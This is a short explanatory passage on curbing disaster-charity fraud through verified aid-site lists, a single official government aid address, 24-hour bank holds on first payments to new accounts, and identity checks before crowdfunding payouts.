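Donors who can easily find a real appeal do not need to recognise every false one. BforeAI recommends that governments and relief agencies spread the addresses of verified aid sites through the media, social platforms and emergency broadcasts as soon as possible after a disaster. But someone must check each group on the list, new volunteer groups will wait longest, and donors may wrongly take a missing name as a sign of fraud. Showing when the list was last updated and how groups can apply to join it would help.

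Using the same official address in every disaster avoids much of this work. A state could take all aid applications through one page on its existing government site and teach people the address in calm years. Filters would have no new domain to flag, and survivors would have a simple reason to doubt a message with any other link. This works for government aid, but donors still need the list because they choose among many charities.

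Banks can act later than anyone else because they control the payment. A bank could hold every first payment to a newly opened account for 24 hours. In the campaigns that Oest and colleagues measured, anti-phishing services detected the page a little under nine hours after the first victim's visit, on average. Even if that victim paid at once, the bank would still have the money for about 15 hours after the detection. The hold would also delay the first donations to a legitimate relief fund with a new account by a day.

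Those times come from fake pages that imitated one financial brand. An invented charity may take much longer to attract notice, because its donors expect nothing in return and many never learn they were defrauded. A payment can usually be recalled only while the money is still in the recipient's account, which leaves little time with instant transfers and none with cryptocurrency.

Crowdfunding platforms are well placed to act on early warning because they can hold donations until the organiser withdraws them. A platform could accept donations from the first hour of an emergency but pay out only after the organiser proves who they are and how the money will reach the survivors. Families who need cash on the first day would suffer most from the wait, so a platform could release a small sum immediately and the rest after the check.
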